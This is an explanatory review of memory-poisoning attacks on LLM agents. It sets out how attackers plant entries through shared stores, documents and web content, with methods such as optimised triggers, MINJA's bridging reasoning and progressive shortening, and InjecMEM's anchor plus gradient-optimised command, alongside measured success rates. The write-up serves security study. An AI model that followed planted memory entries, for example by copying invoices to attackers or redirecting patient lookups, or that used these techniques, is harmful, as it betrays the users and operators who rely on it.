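# Memory injection in LLM agents: how many planted entries change behaviour, and which of them retrieval ranking filters out

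## How an agent's memory works and where an attacker can enter

Memory injection, also called memory poisoning, is an attack on agents built on large language models. An attacker gets a false or malicious entry into the agent's memory store, the collection of entries that the agent writes to and reads from across sessions. The entry can change what the agent does weeks later, in sessions the attacker never sees. An entry counts as planted whether the attacker wrote it or the agent wrote it after reading something the attacker had left for it.

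The store exists because a language model processes only the text in its context window, which has a fixed length and is cleared when the session ends. Without a store, an agent that handles a company's email would have to relearn its user's habits every session. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, trace how developers worked around these limits. Some early agents kept a running log and cut off the oldest part when the window filled, others searched a database of past interactions, and recent ones add, rewrite and delete their own notes as they work.

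The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides agent memory into factual, experiential and working memory. Factual memory holds user profiles, preferences and facts about the world. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) defines experiential memory as records of past tasks and the strategies an agent distils from them. Given a new request, the agent looks up a similar old one and copies the steps that succeeded. Working memory holds temporary information for the current task, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect has little use for it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) add procedural memory, which holds instruction sets that the agent loads and follows step by step. They rate it a higher-impact target because it governs execution directly.

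A single storage format can hold more than one of these kinds of memory. When a long session overflows the context window, many agents condense it into a summary, which may mix user facts with task records. Other agents keep memory files, which are plain text documents that the agent edits and that its software may load at the start of every session.

### One cycle of writing, retrieving and acting

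*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. With a few invented details added, the cycle runs as follows.

A user asks the agent to summarise the inbox. In one message, an outsider mentions in passing that the user likes a copy of every outgoing invoice sent to a billing address, which belongs to the attacker. The agent summarises the inbox accurately. Afterwards the memory writer, the component that decides what to store and in what wording, reviews the session and records that the user prefers invoice copies sent to that address. The entry doesn't show that its only basis was the outsider's email. It lacks provenance, a record of the channel it came through, and Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking provenance in current systems.

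Three weeks later the user asks the agent to send the March invoice to a client. The software searches the store with this request and pastes the line about invoice copies into the context window, along with a handful of related notes. The model reads the preference beside the request and sends the invoice with a copy to the attacker. The client has the invoice and the user sees a finished task. Without a memory store the email might have leaked one invoice, as Yang and colleagues point out, but the stored line can leak every later invoice too. The new session also goes to the memory writer, which may well record that invoices go out with a copy to the billing address, adding a second entry that supports the first.

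An attack can fail at any of these steps. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the writer may discard the attacker's point or summarise it away, the search may rank other notes above it, and the model may ignore the note or trust other evidence more. A careful designer would want the attack to fail at the last step. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an imported note that tells an agent to name a different payee in future expense summaries. They argue that permission to supply information does not give a source authority to set rules for later behaviour. An agent could store the note and still decline to follow it.

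An attacker can enter the cycle in several ways. The most demanding is direct access to the store. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, relies on this access, but Zang and colleagues doubt that an attacker would have it in many practical deployments. If several users share one store, an attacker among them can send ordinary queries and let the agent store the results. An attacker can also plant content that the agent reads while doing someone else's task, as with the invoice email.

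On that route, the steps the attacker's text must survive depend on which component writes the memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested both common designs. In one, the assistant itself calls a save tool, as ChatGPT does. In the other, a separate program extracts facts from the conversation, as in the open-source system Mem0. In the study, this program received only the user's question and the assistant's answer, not the uploaded document, so the attacker's claim had to appear in the answer before the program could store it.

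### How similarity search picks entries

A large store will not fit into every prompt, so the software has to choose. The usual method starts with an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text, such that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The software computes one for each entry and one for the incoming query. It then compares the query's embedding **q** with an entry's embedding **m** by cosine similarity:

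$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{m}) = \frac{\sum_i q_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when each is drawn as an arrow. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a made-up example with two numbers each shows how the scoring works. For a query at (3, 4), an entry at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and an entry at (4, −3) scores 0. An entry at (6, 8) scores 1 because it points the same way as the query, and its greater length doesn't affect the score.

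Top-k retrieval then returns the k highest-scoring entries, however low their scores are. Ties aside, a planted entry is returned exactly when fewer than k other entries score higher, so its retrieval depends on the rest of the store as well as its own wording. Many good notes about invoices may keep a planted one out, but if the store has none, the planted one is returned even with a mediocre score. Pulipaka and colleagues ran one of their retrieval tests this way, with 40 to 60 entries in the store, k set to 5 or 15, and no minimum score. At k = 15, the search returns at least a quarter of such a store whatever the user asks.

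Typical values of k are small. In the five memory systems that Yang and colleagues compared, the basic limits ranged from 5 to 20, though some systems add linked notes or always-visible blocks. With a small limit, planted entries can make up a much larger fraction of the retrieved entries than of the whole store. Suppose a store of 1,000 entries contains two planted ones, and both are among the five retrieved, which are the only entries the model receives. The store share, the planted fraction of the whole store, is 0.2%, while the context share, the planted fraction of the retrieved entries, is 40%.

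Some agents skip ranking. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as placing every stored memory in context, so a planted entry that gets written is always retrieved. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted content came back in an agent run with five models, each run starting from a fresh sandbox. The content came back every time through channels that the software loads by default, and about half the time through channels that depend on a search. In 79.4% of the cases where stored content failed to come back, the main reason was that the agent never ran a search, not that ranking filtered the content out.

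### What separates memory injection from neighbouring attacks

Prompt injection is the practice of placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. In its familiar form it lasts one session, and "the effect typically disappears when it ends", according to David Kasabji, a threat-intelligence specialist whom O'Flaherty (2026) interviewed for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. Memory injection can overlap with prompt injection. Xie and colleagues treat the delivery path (the user's own input or outside content) and the duration (one session or several) as separate questions, and on that view the invoice email is an indirect prompt injection whose effect happens to cross sessions. They liken it to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a malicious script in a website's database and later visitors' browsers run it. However, a planted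 entry need not contain an instruction at all. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network manual that describes retyping one's password at a certain address as standard procedure. An agent can store that description as a fact, since it reads like one.

Poisoning a fixed document collection is even closer to memory injection. Many systems answer questions by searching a library that the operator has assembled (retrieval-augmented generation), and an attacker who gets a document into the library faces the same similarity ranking. But the library has no memory writer. Zang and colleagues measured how the writer affects attacks, using four published attacks, four memory systems and 100 test cases. Searches found the attack texts 93.1% of the time when they were put straight into the store, but 77.9% of the time when they had to pass through the writer first, because rewriting removed some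 of the wording that matched later queries. Tuning a text for search also reduced the share of attempts in which the attacker's meaning survived writing, from 59.4% to 47.3%. Results from fixed collections will therefore tend to overstate how well an attack works when it has to go through a writer.

Lam and colleagues observe that errors accumulate in a store that the agent keeps rewriting, whereas an error in a fixed collection stays within a single retrieval step. This difference also favours the attacker. The second invoice note above is a small example of errors accumulating.

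Training-data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. The attacker plants examples in the text used to train the model, and training on them changes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. This exposes everyone who uses the model, and deleting a record cannot undo it. Memory injection does not change the parameters and affects only the users of one memory store. The operator can in principle undo it by deleting the planted entry, provided they also find everything the agent has since derived from it.

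### The three-factor chain

The cycle translates directly into a product:

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{write and retrieve})$$

The vertical bar means "given". The write rate is the share of planting attempts that leave the attacker's meaning in the store. The retrieval rate is the share of later queries that return at least one planted entry, and in the product it must be measured only over attempts where the write succeeded. The action rate is the share of cases where the agent does what the attacker wanted after retrieving a planted entry. Because each factor is conditional on the steps before it, the product does not require the stages to be independent.

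In a hypothetical example, an attacker makes 100 attempts, and 50 leave an entry in the store. Later queries retrieve the entry in 20 of those cases (40%), and the agent acts on it in 10 (half of the 20). The chance that an attempt changes the agent's behaviour is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. If every attempt left an entry, the chance would rise only to 20%. A filter that halved the retrieval rate would cut it from 10% to 5%.

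That 10% applies to a single later task. The later-task effect rate, the share of all tasks after planting in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim, would also be 10% if every task resembled this one. But once an entry is written to memory, it can take effect on any later task. With a one-in-five chance per task, it would take effect at least once in ten tasks about 89% of the time, if the tasks were independent. Counting the failed writes, about 45% of all attempts would succeed at least once. Studies report both the per-task rate and the share of attempts that succeed at least once, and the two can differ widely.

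The factors need to be reported separately, as the online-shopping tests of Xie and colleagues show. The GLM-5.1 agent stored only 37.0% of attempted injections, but it retrieved 93.3% of those and acted on every one it retrieved, giving an overall success rate of 34.6%. The agent using the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B stored 96.3%, retrieved 74.4% of those and acted on 39.6% of what it retrieved, giving 28.4% overall. The overall rates are not far apart, but stricter control over what is stored would help the Llama agent much more than the GLM agent. Multiplying the three factors gives the overall rate only within one set of cases. Their averages over all models and scenarios multiply to 43.2%, while the measured overall rate was 41.9%.

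### The same abbreviations for different stages

Papers in this field use the same abbreviations for different measurements. "ASR", usually short for attack success rate, measures writing to memory in MPBench, the benchmark of Dash and colleagues. In MemoryDojo it measures whether the agent obeys the malicious text in the same session it reads it, before memory is involved. In MemHarmBench it measures behaviour in a later session. "RSR" measures retrieval in MemoryDojo, but in MPBench it measures later behaviour, combining retrieval and action in one figure. One group uses "IR" for injection, and another uses it for incorporation, which means retrieval.

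| Source | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Action rate | Combined figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues (MPBench) | ASR | not separate | not separate | RSR: retrieval and action together, written cases only |
| Yang and colleagues (MemoryDojo) | ISR | RSR, failed writes included | BRT given retrieval | BRT: later-task effect rate |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | IR | RR | AUR | E2E: whole chain |
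| Xie and colleagues | WSR | IR | AR | E2E-ASR: whole chain |
| Zang and colleagues | WSR | RSR@K, failed writes included | not separate | AUR: whole chain |
| Wang and colleagues (MemHarmBench) | PMIR | not separate | not separate | ASR: retrieval and action together, written cases only |

The RSR already accounts for failed writes, so multiplying it by the write rate counts those failures twice. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a Mem0 store that started empty and an unoptimised attack text, Yang and colleagues report a write rate of 60.75%, an RSR of 56.70% and an action rate of 13.93%. Multiplying the RSR by the action rate gives the later-task effect rate they report, 7.90%. Including the write rate as well would wrongly give 4.8%. Zang and colleagues, testing their own attack with GPT-5.4, 1,000 harmless entries in the store and k = 5, report an RSR of 94.2% but a write rate of only 76.1%. Their RSR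 can exceed the write rate because they count any retrieved entry that derives from the attack text, even if the writer had removed the harmful part.

Studies also differ in how strictly they define a successful write. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the store keeps the complete rule, with its trigger, target, value and scope. Yang and colleagues accept a fragment of the meaning, which partly explains their write rates near 100% for four of the five memory systems.

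## Planting entries by sending the agent ordinary queries

Early research on memory injection assumed an attacker with more access than an ordinary user. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker add entries directly to the store and inspect the embedding model that ranks them, on the grounds that some agents use a third-party retrieval service or rely on sources anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Newer attacks need only the chat box available to every user, and they get the agent to write the planted entry itself.

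### AgentPoison's trigger

Each entry that AgentPoison plants is a worked example that pairs an ordinary question containing a short trigger phrase with a solution ending in the attacker's chosen action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. The agent behaves normally until a request contains the trigger, when the search returns the planted examples and the model copies them.

A phrase picked at random would not work reliably, because the rest of the request also affects the embedding. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for a trigger *x* that solves

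$$\min_x\; L_{\text{uni}}(x)+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{tar}}(x)\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\;\; L_{\text{coh}}(x)\le\eta_{\text{coh}}$$

The uniqueness loss, L_uni, is the negative of the average distance between questions with the trigger and clusters of ordinary questions. Lowering it pushes the triggered questions into an empty region of the embedding space. The compactness loss, L_cpt, is the triggered questions' average distance from their centre, and λ sets its weight. A trigger that makes both losses low puts any request containing it near the planted entries and far from the genuine ones. The two constraints, with limits set by the η terms, require the model to be likely enough to take the target action (L_tar) and the text to read naturally enough (L_coh). The search starts from a phrase related to the agent's task and swaps one token (a word or word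 fragment) at a time. Removing the uniqueness loss cut retrieval from 65.5% to 25.5% for a question-answering agent running on GPT-3.5.

Chen and colleagues tested three agents, with memory stores of 700 to 23,000 entries, on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models. In 81.2% of triggered tests, the agent retrieved only planted entries. The harmful outcome occurred in 62.6% of triggered tests, so the attack success rate of over 80% in the paper's abstract matches the retrieval rate rather than the rate of harm. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed.

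This attacker must edit the store and also needs the victim's request to contain the trigger. An ordinary user cannot add a trigger to someone else's request.

### How MINJA gets the agent to write the entry

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe MINJA, an attack in which the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. It does require that all users' tasks go into one shared store. The agents they attacked save each task as a pair of the user's query and the agent's reasoning. The search ranks these pairs by the stored query alone, and the model imitates the closest few.

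The attacker chooses a victim term and a target term, which are patient A and patient B in the paper's running example. When someone later asks for A's prescription, the attacker wants the agent to look up B's instead, which could lead A to take the wrong medicine. A memory entry that pairs an innocent question about A with reasoning about B would cause this mistake. But the agent writes the reasoning, and it has no reason to look up B when asked about A.

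MINJA uses a bridging step, a false statement that A's data is saved under B, placed at the start of the agent's reasoning. It fits any question about A, so the attacker doesn't have to guess what the victim will ask. To make the agent write it, the attacker adds an indication prompt to a genuine question about A, a short chain of claims that A's records have moved and that the agent should consult B's. An agent that accepts the claims opens its reasoning with the bridging step, queries the database for B and saves the task to memory.

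The saved query still contains the attacker's extra sentences, which no real user would type. So the attacker asks the same question again with the last part of the indication prompt removed, then again with more removed, until only the harmless question is left. Dong and colleagues call this progressive shortening. Each version closely resembles the one before, so the search returns the previous round's entry and the model imitates its reasoning. In an example from the hospital database MIMIC-III, the last query asks only for one patient's first recorded weight, but the agent's code looks up a different patient.

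A made-up calculation shows why the shortened entry ranks higher. Each text gets two numbers, one for what it shares with the victim's question and one for everything else, so the victim's question is at (1, 0). An entry whose query carries the full indication prompt might be at (3, 4) and have a cosine similarity of 0.6. With half the prompt removed, it might move to (4, 3) and score 0.8. With only a similar question about A left, it might reach (12, 5) and score 0.92. If the store holds enough genuine entries scoring 0.85 to fill the k places, only the last version is retrieved. That version still contains the false claim, but now in its reasoning, which the ranking does not use.

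The evidence that shortening matters is weaker than this account suggests. Dong and colleagues tested the attack without shortening on three victim-target pairs from eICU, another hospital database. The write rate dropped from 93.3% to 75.6%, but attack success fell only from 87.8% to 82.2%, or about five queries in 90. This is probably because the store held few genuine entries about the victim term, so even a poorly ranked planted entry was retrieved. Shortening may matter more in a fuller store, which the test did not cover.

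### MINJA's results

Dong and colleagues attacked three kinds of agent using four datasets. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing database code, RAP shops on a simulated website called Webshop, and a question-answering agent takes MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each of the six settings had nine victim-target pairs. For each pair, the researchers sent 10 or 15 attack questions mixed in with 30 or 50 questions from other users, then asked the agent 10 or 30 new questions containing the victim term.

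| Agent and dataset | Model | What the attacker redirects | Write rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | one patient to another | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | one drug to another | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4 | one product to another | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4o | one product to another | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | the right answer to a letter four places on | 100.0% | 68.9% |
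| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | the right answer to a letter four places on | 100.0% | 68.9% |

The success rate averages 98.2% for writing entries to memory and 76.8% for the attack. The second figure covers the whole chain, because it is the share of all victim questions that produced the attacker's reasoning. It applies only to questions that contain the victim term, so the effect rate across all later tasks would be lower. The paper doesn't report retrieval and action separately, so it is unclear which accounts for the failures.

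The write rates are so high partly because these agents have almost no way to reject an entry. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent store every task. RAP stores only successful purchases, but the user, who is the attacker here, judges whether a purchase succeeded. *MINJA*'s figures are therefore weak evidence about agents whose memory writer selects and rewords what it keeps. *MemPoison* (2026) attacks memory writers of this kind, including Mem0, and normally plants its entry in a single turn.

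Attack success varied widely between pairs. On MMLU with GPT-4o it ranged from 30% to 100%, though each pair had only ten test questions, so one answer changes the rate by ten points. MIMIC-III was the hardest dataset to attack, and success there fell further when Dong and colleagues added more harmless queries. Genuine records about the victim can lower attack success even more. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with GPT-4o-mini and a single pair of patients, success fell from 62% to about 6% once the store held six genuine records.

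DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model, was no safer. When it ran the question-answering agent, it produced the attacker's reasoning more than 90% of the time. The attack had little effect on other users in the hospital and shopping tests, where average accuracy on questions without the victim term fell by less than two points. On MMLU it fell by ten points, which might expose the attack.

An earlier attack on the same memory store made a later one less likely to succeed. When Dong and colleagues first planted entries for one pair of patients, the success rate of a later attack on another pair fell from 50% to 30% on MIMIC-III. In a similar test on eICU, it fell from 86.7% to 70%.

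MINJA's indication prompts contain an explicit false redirection, which a screening model could look for. Two attacks from 2026 are designed to remove that clue by spreading the harm over several entries. *MemIncept* searches for a set of harmless-looking queries that together lead the agent to the attacker's goal. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* uses tasks and lessons, each of which appears benign on its own. A check that examines one entry at a time could approve every part of such an attack.

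### Whether users share a store

MINJA fails if every user has a separate store, because the victim's searches never reach the attacker's entries. Dong and colleagues reply that shared stores are common. They give ChatGPT as one example, saying that its "Improve the model for everyone" setting enables all users to share their saved memories. They seem to have misread this setting, which, according to OpenAI's help page, lets the company use chats and saved memories to improve its models. Using memories for training does not mean that one user's agent retrieves another user's memories.

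GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, is a better example. According to GitHub's documentation, stored facts about a code repository are available to everyone who uses Copilot Memory there, while personal preferences are available only to their owner. However, GitHub (2026) explains in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* that only the actions of contributors with write permission can create these memories. An attacker would therefore have to be one of these contributors or take over one of their accounts.

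Hospital staff may also share one memory store. Sunil and colleagues argue that doctors and nurses would do so because one person's queries are useful to the others. The attacker would then be an insider with a login, a narrower threat than the one Dong and colleagues describe, in which any user could become an attacker.

Shared stores may become more common, since an agent can learn more from many users than from one. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a memory that shares reusable experience between users and keeps their preferences separate. This would stop one user's false preference from reaching another, but it would not stop MINJA, which plants task experience. A system that separates users badly can also expose them to one another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work that traced leaks between users to pooled retrieval, in which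 a search returned somebody else's entries and could return a planted one in the same way.

For agents that keep a separate memory store for each user, Dong and colleagues rely on account hijacking. They argue that taking over a user's account is still far easier than getting the system-level access that earlier attacks assumed. That is probably true, but someone who controls the account can already read its data and give the agent orders. Planting an entry adds persistence, because the entry can remain after the owner changes the password. The attacker must also hijack a separate account for each victim, whereas a shared store exposes all users at once.

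### InjecMEM: one message aimed at a topic

MINJA needs a series of messages and a particular victim term. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) needs only one message, aimed at a whole topic, such as health. The attacker also chooses a fixed output for the agent to give when someone asks about that topic. The researchers used an insulting refusal, which is easy to detect and gives no dangerous advice.

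The message has two parts, an anchor that gets it retrieved and a command that controls the answer. Tian and colleagues designed it mainly for MemoryOS, a memory system that keeps the original text of each exchange. Recent exchanges stay in a short queue, and older ones move into topic groups based on both embedding similarity and keyword overlap. A search picks the best-matching groups and then the best exchanges within them.

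The anchor exploits both signals. It names the topic, tells the system which keywords to record and lists many things that people ask about, such as dozens of symptoms for health. This pulls the embedding towards the middle of the topic, where it is fairly close to almost any health question. AgentPoison instead moves its entries into an empty region of the embedding space, where they have no competition but only queries containing a trigger can retrieve them. InjecMEM needs no trigger and no knowledge of the embedding model, but its entry has to compete with every genuine exchange about health.

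The command has a different problem. By the time the model sees it, it may be anywhere in a long prompt, among memories that the attacker has never read. Tian and colleagues therefore looked for a command *c* that minimises

$$L(c)=\mathbb{E}_{(i,p)}\left[-\log P_\theta\big(y_\star \mid C_{i,p}(c)\big)\right]$$

C_{i,p}(c) is the full prompt made by inserting the command at position *p* in the *i*-th of several invented prompts. The target output is y⋆, and P_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives that output after reading the prompt. The negative logarithm of this probability is a penalty that is zero if the output is certain and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The 𝔼 averages the penalty over prompts and positions.

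The logarithm makes the search select commands that work throughout a prompt. Suppose one command produces the target with probability 0.5 near the end of a prompt and 0.01 in the middle, while another produces it with probability 0.2 in both places. The first has the higher average probability (0.255 against 0.2), but its average penalty is also higher (2.65 against 1.61, using natural logarithms), so the search selects the second.

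The search resembles AgentPoison's. It uses gradients to find promising token replacements, tries a batch of edited commands and keeps the one with the lowest loss, which results in a string of near-gibberish. Computing the gradients requires the model's parameters, so the attacker needs a copy of the model that runs the agent.

Training over many positions was essential. Tian and colleagues tried three older methods with the same kind of anchor, including a plain instruction and a command optimised for a single prompt, and none of them ever produced the target output.

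### What the 76.6% measures

InjecMEM's main success rate, 76.6%, is an action rate, so it counts only cases where the planted entry was retrieved. Tian and colleagues measured it on MemoryOS with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They tested 19 topics with about 50 questions each and ten repetitions. Before each attack, they filled the memory store with conversations drawn from a collection of 944.

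The end-to-end figure depends on how many later questions one counts, because retrieval declines as the store changes. The last column below multiplies each retrieval rate by the action rate, which is assumed to stay at 76.6%.

| Questions on the topic since planting | Retrieval, ordinary paragraph as anchor | Retrieval, InjecMEM | InjecMEM end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 58.1% | 61.4% | 47.0% |
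| The first 10 | 25.2% | 42.6% | 32.6% |
| The first 50 | 8.8% | 35.4% | 27.1% |

Tian and colleagues give an overall end-to-end rate of 35.6%, which is 76.6% of a 46.5% retrieval rate. That retrieval rate is the plain average of the three InjecMEM retrieval rates in the table, so it gives the first question as much weight as the first fifty together. For an attacker who cares about lasting influence, 27.1% is the fairer number.

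The anchor's main benefit is persistence. An ordinary paragraph about the topic does almost as well on the first question but has nearly stopped working by the fiftieth. The averages for InjecMEM imply a retrieval rate of about 41% for questions 2 to 10 and 34% for questions 11 to 50, so most of the decline comes early. The test favoured the attacker because the researchers added only conversations about other topics after the attack. A user who often discussed health would keep adding genuine health entries that compete with the planted one. The 50-question test also assumes that the user doesn't react. At 27.1%, a user would receive the insult about 14 times in 50 questions, and most people would investigate long before that. A less noticeable target output might last longer, but the paper doesn't measure one.

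Results were similar when Tian and colleagues filled the memory store with real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The end-to-end rate on the first question was 46.0% for health and 40.7% for finance. The attack did worse on MemGPT, an agent framework that lays out retrieved memories differently. The search retrieved the planted entry 37.2% of the time, and the agent followed its command in 48.6% of those cases, for an end-to-end rate of 18.1%. The researchers reused the command they had optimised for MemoryOS, so one optimised for MemGPT might do better.

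InjecMEM also depends on the store keeping the attacker's exact words. A memory writer that summarises each exchange would probably destroy the command, since its effect comes from a precise sequence of tokens. Tian and colleagues leave such systems to future work and suggest that an attacker might need several messages to succeed against them.

The attacker also needs a copy of the model, which limits the attack further. The command optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still worked 75.6% of the time on a fine-tuned version of that model, but it failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Optimising on the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions together raised the action rate to 36.8% on the 3-billion version and 64.2% on the 14-billion version. A command trained jointly on Qwen and Mistral models scored zero on Llama. But an attacker who doesn't know which of these models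 an agent uses can join the commands made for each into one string. The combined string worked on Qwen, Mistral and Llama between 66% and 78% of the time once the agent had retrieved it. Tian and colleagues did not test any closed model, such as GPT or Claude, whose parameters an attacker could not obtain.

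## Planting entries through content the agent reads

MINJA and InjecMEM both need an attacker who can prompt the agent directly. An attacker on the indirect route, like the sender of the invoice email, can work without an account by controlling something the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool. A private memory store doesn't prevent this, because the agent writes the entry during the victim's own session. But the attacker usually gets only one attempt, doesn't know what the user asked the agent to do and never finds out whether the agent stored anything.

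In October 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, used a malicious web page to plant entries in the memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building AI applications. Dash and colleagues list this demonstration among the early real-world cases. Several studies from 2026 measure how often such attacks work.

### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory. In an explicit write, the agent reads an instruction to remember something and copies the content into memory without further thought. In a policy-driven write, the agent follows a standing rule in its system prompt (the developer's instructions), such as "save relevant information", and the model decides what qualifies. In a compaction write, the agent condenses the conversation into notes when the context window fills up or the session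 ends. In an experience-to-procedure write, the agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable set of steps.

Attacks differ by channel. For explicit writes, an attacker can plant a plain command or a conditional one that takes effect when the user gives a common affirmative reply. An attacker can exploit compaction by repeating a claim in several places, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. For policy-driven writes, the attacker can state a false fact with no instruction in it or fake a record of an earlier success. MemoryGraft, a 2025 attack, plants such fake records through documents. An experience-to-procedure attack adds a harmful step to a task that the agent is likely to save as a procedure.

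The benchmark MPBench tests these attacks in 3,240 cases. Dash and colleagues ran it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. In the table, "followed" is the share of written entries that changed the agent's behaviour in a later session on a related topic.

| Attack | OpenClaw, written | OpenClaw, followed | Hermes, written | Hermes, followed |
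|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Fake record of past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The whole chain succeeds about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and about 43% on Hermes, based on multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve more aggressively are easier to poison. Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, a length an attacker can easily reach. It also loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's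 agent has to decide to run a search.

The explanation is plausible, and it agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that agents often fail to search their memory at all. But OpenClaw and Hermes differ in several ways, and the study did not change only the write policy or only the loading rule within one agent, so its results don't show how much each contributes. For some tasks, including email and web browsing, the researchers also pasted the attack text into the prompt under a label and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. An agent without that warning might store more.

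### False memories about the user

The sleeper memory poisoning study by Pulipaka and colleagues (May 2026) examines false statements about the user, such as that they prefer a certain brand or always want exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attacker hides the statement in a document that the user later gives to the assistant. The attack text is a fixed template with a slot for the statement, so the attacker can reuse it for any claim and in any document.

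To find the template, Pulipaka and colleagues had one language model propose wordings and another play the assistant. A critic model diagnosed whether each failure came from the assistant ignoring the text, distrusting it, seeing no connection to the user or saving the memory in the wrong format. The proposer then used this feedback to revise the wording. This produced 30 candidates, and the researchers chose one by testing them on two Claude models. They did not tune the template on any of the six models in the main test.

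That test used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, with documents from 15 sources such as news, court cases, computer code and patents. The false memory was meant to change what the assistant says in 500 pairs and what an agent does in the other 200. In each table cell, the first write rate is for an assistant with its own save tool, and the second is for a separate program that extracts facts from the conversation. The last two columns give action rates when the later task was related to the planted entry.

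| Model | Stored, aimed at answers | Stored, aimed at actions | Changed answers | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 80.4% | 97.0% / 61.5% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 75.0% | 91.5% / 46.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 13.6% | 6.5% / 5.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 54.2% | 67.0% / 59.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 78.8% | 81.0% / 65.0% | 78% | 82% |
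| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% / 86.4% | 88.5% / 82.5% | 85% | 80% |

How much the wording matters depends on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried an older method that puts the false memory inside a fake customer review. With the save tool, the two GPT models stored fewer than 5% of the statements meant to influence answers, and Claude stored none. Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek stored between 62% and 79%, so an attacker hardly needs the optimised template for those models.

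Commercial claims, such as a preference for a product, were among the easiest goals to plant, as were rules that quietly sabotage a work process. Invented personal details, rules for sending data to an outsider and rules for running malicious commands were harder. Models may refuse the more blatant goals, but hiding a rule in a document can work better than directly asking the model to save it. GPT-5.4 saved 97.0% of the 200 harmful rules for agents when they were hidden in documents, compared with 81.0% when the researchers simply told it to save them.

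Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unusual in refusing openly; other models tended to ignore a failed attack without saying so. Part of a model's resistance comes from the software around it. GPT-5.5 stored fewer planted entries when it ran with prompts and memory tools modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. But Claude remained fairly resistant to harmful rules for agents even in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its training also matters.

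Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed the companies' prompts partly from leaked copies, so the test set-ups may differ from the real products. To check, they tried 25 attacks per model on the live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. All of these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that they carry over to real products, but not how often an untested attack would succeed.

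### What the false memories changed

For the later sessions, Pulipaka and colleagues gave every model the same number of planted entries instead of using those it had stored from documents, because Claude had stored too few to test. The planted entries were worded as a model would record them and mixed with harmless memories. The researchers tested answers in conversations where a simulated user asked three to six questions, and tested actions in simulated OpenClaw workspaces with task files and a user profile. Half the tasks were related to the planted entry.

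GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory meant to change their answers, but they were the least likely of the models tested to answer differently as a result. Claude almost never stored harmful rules, but it followed 60% of those placed in its context during a related task. Most of Claude's protection therefore comes from not storing such rules, and an attacker who found another way to add entries to its memory would face a much weaker defence.

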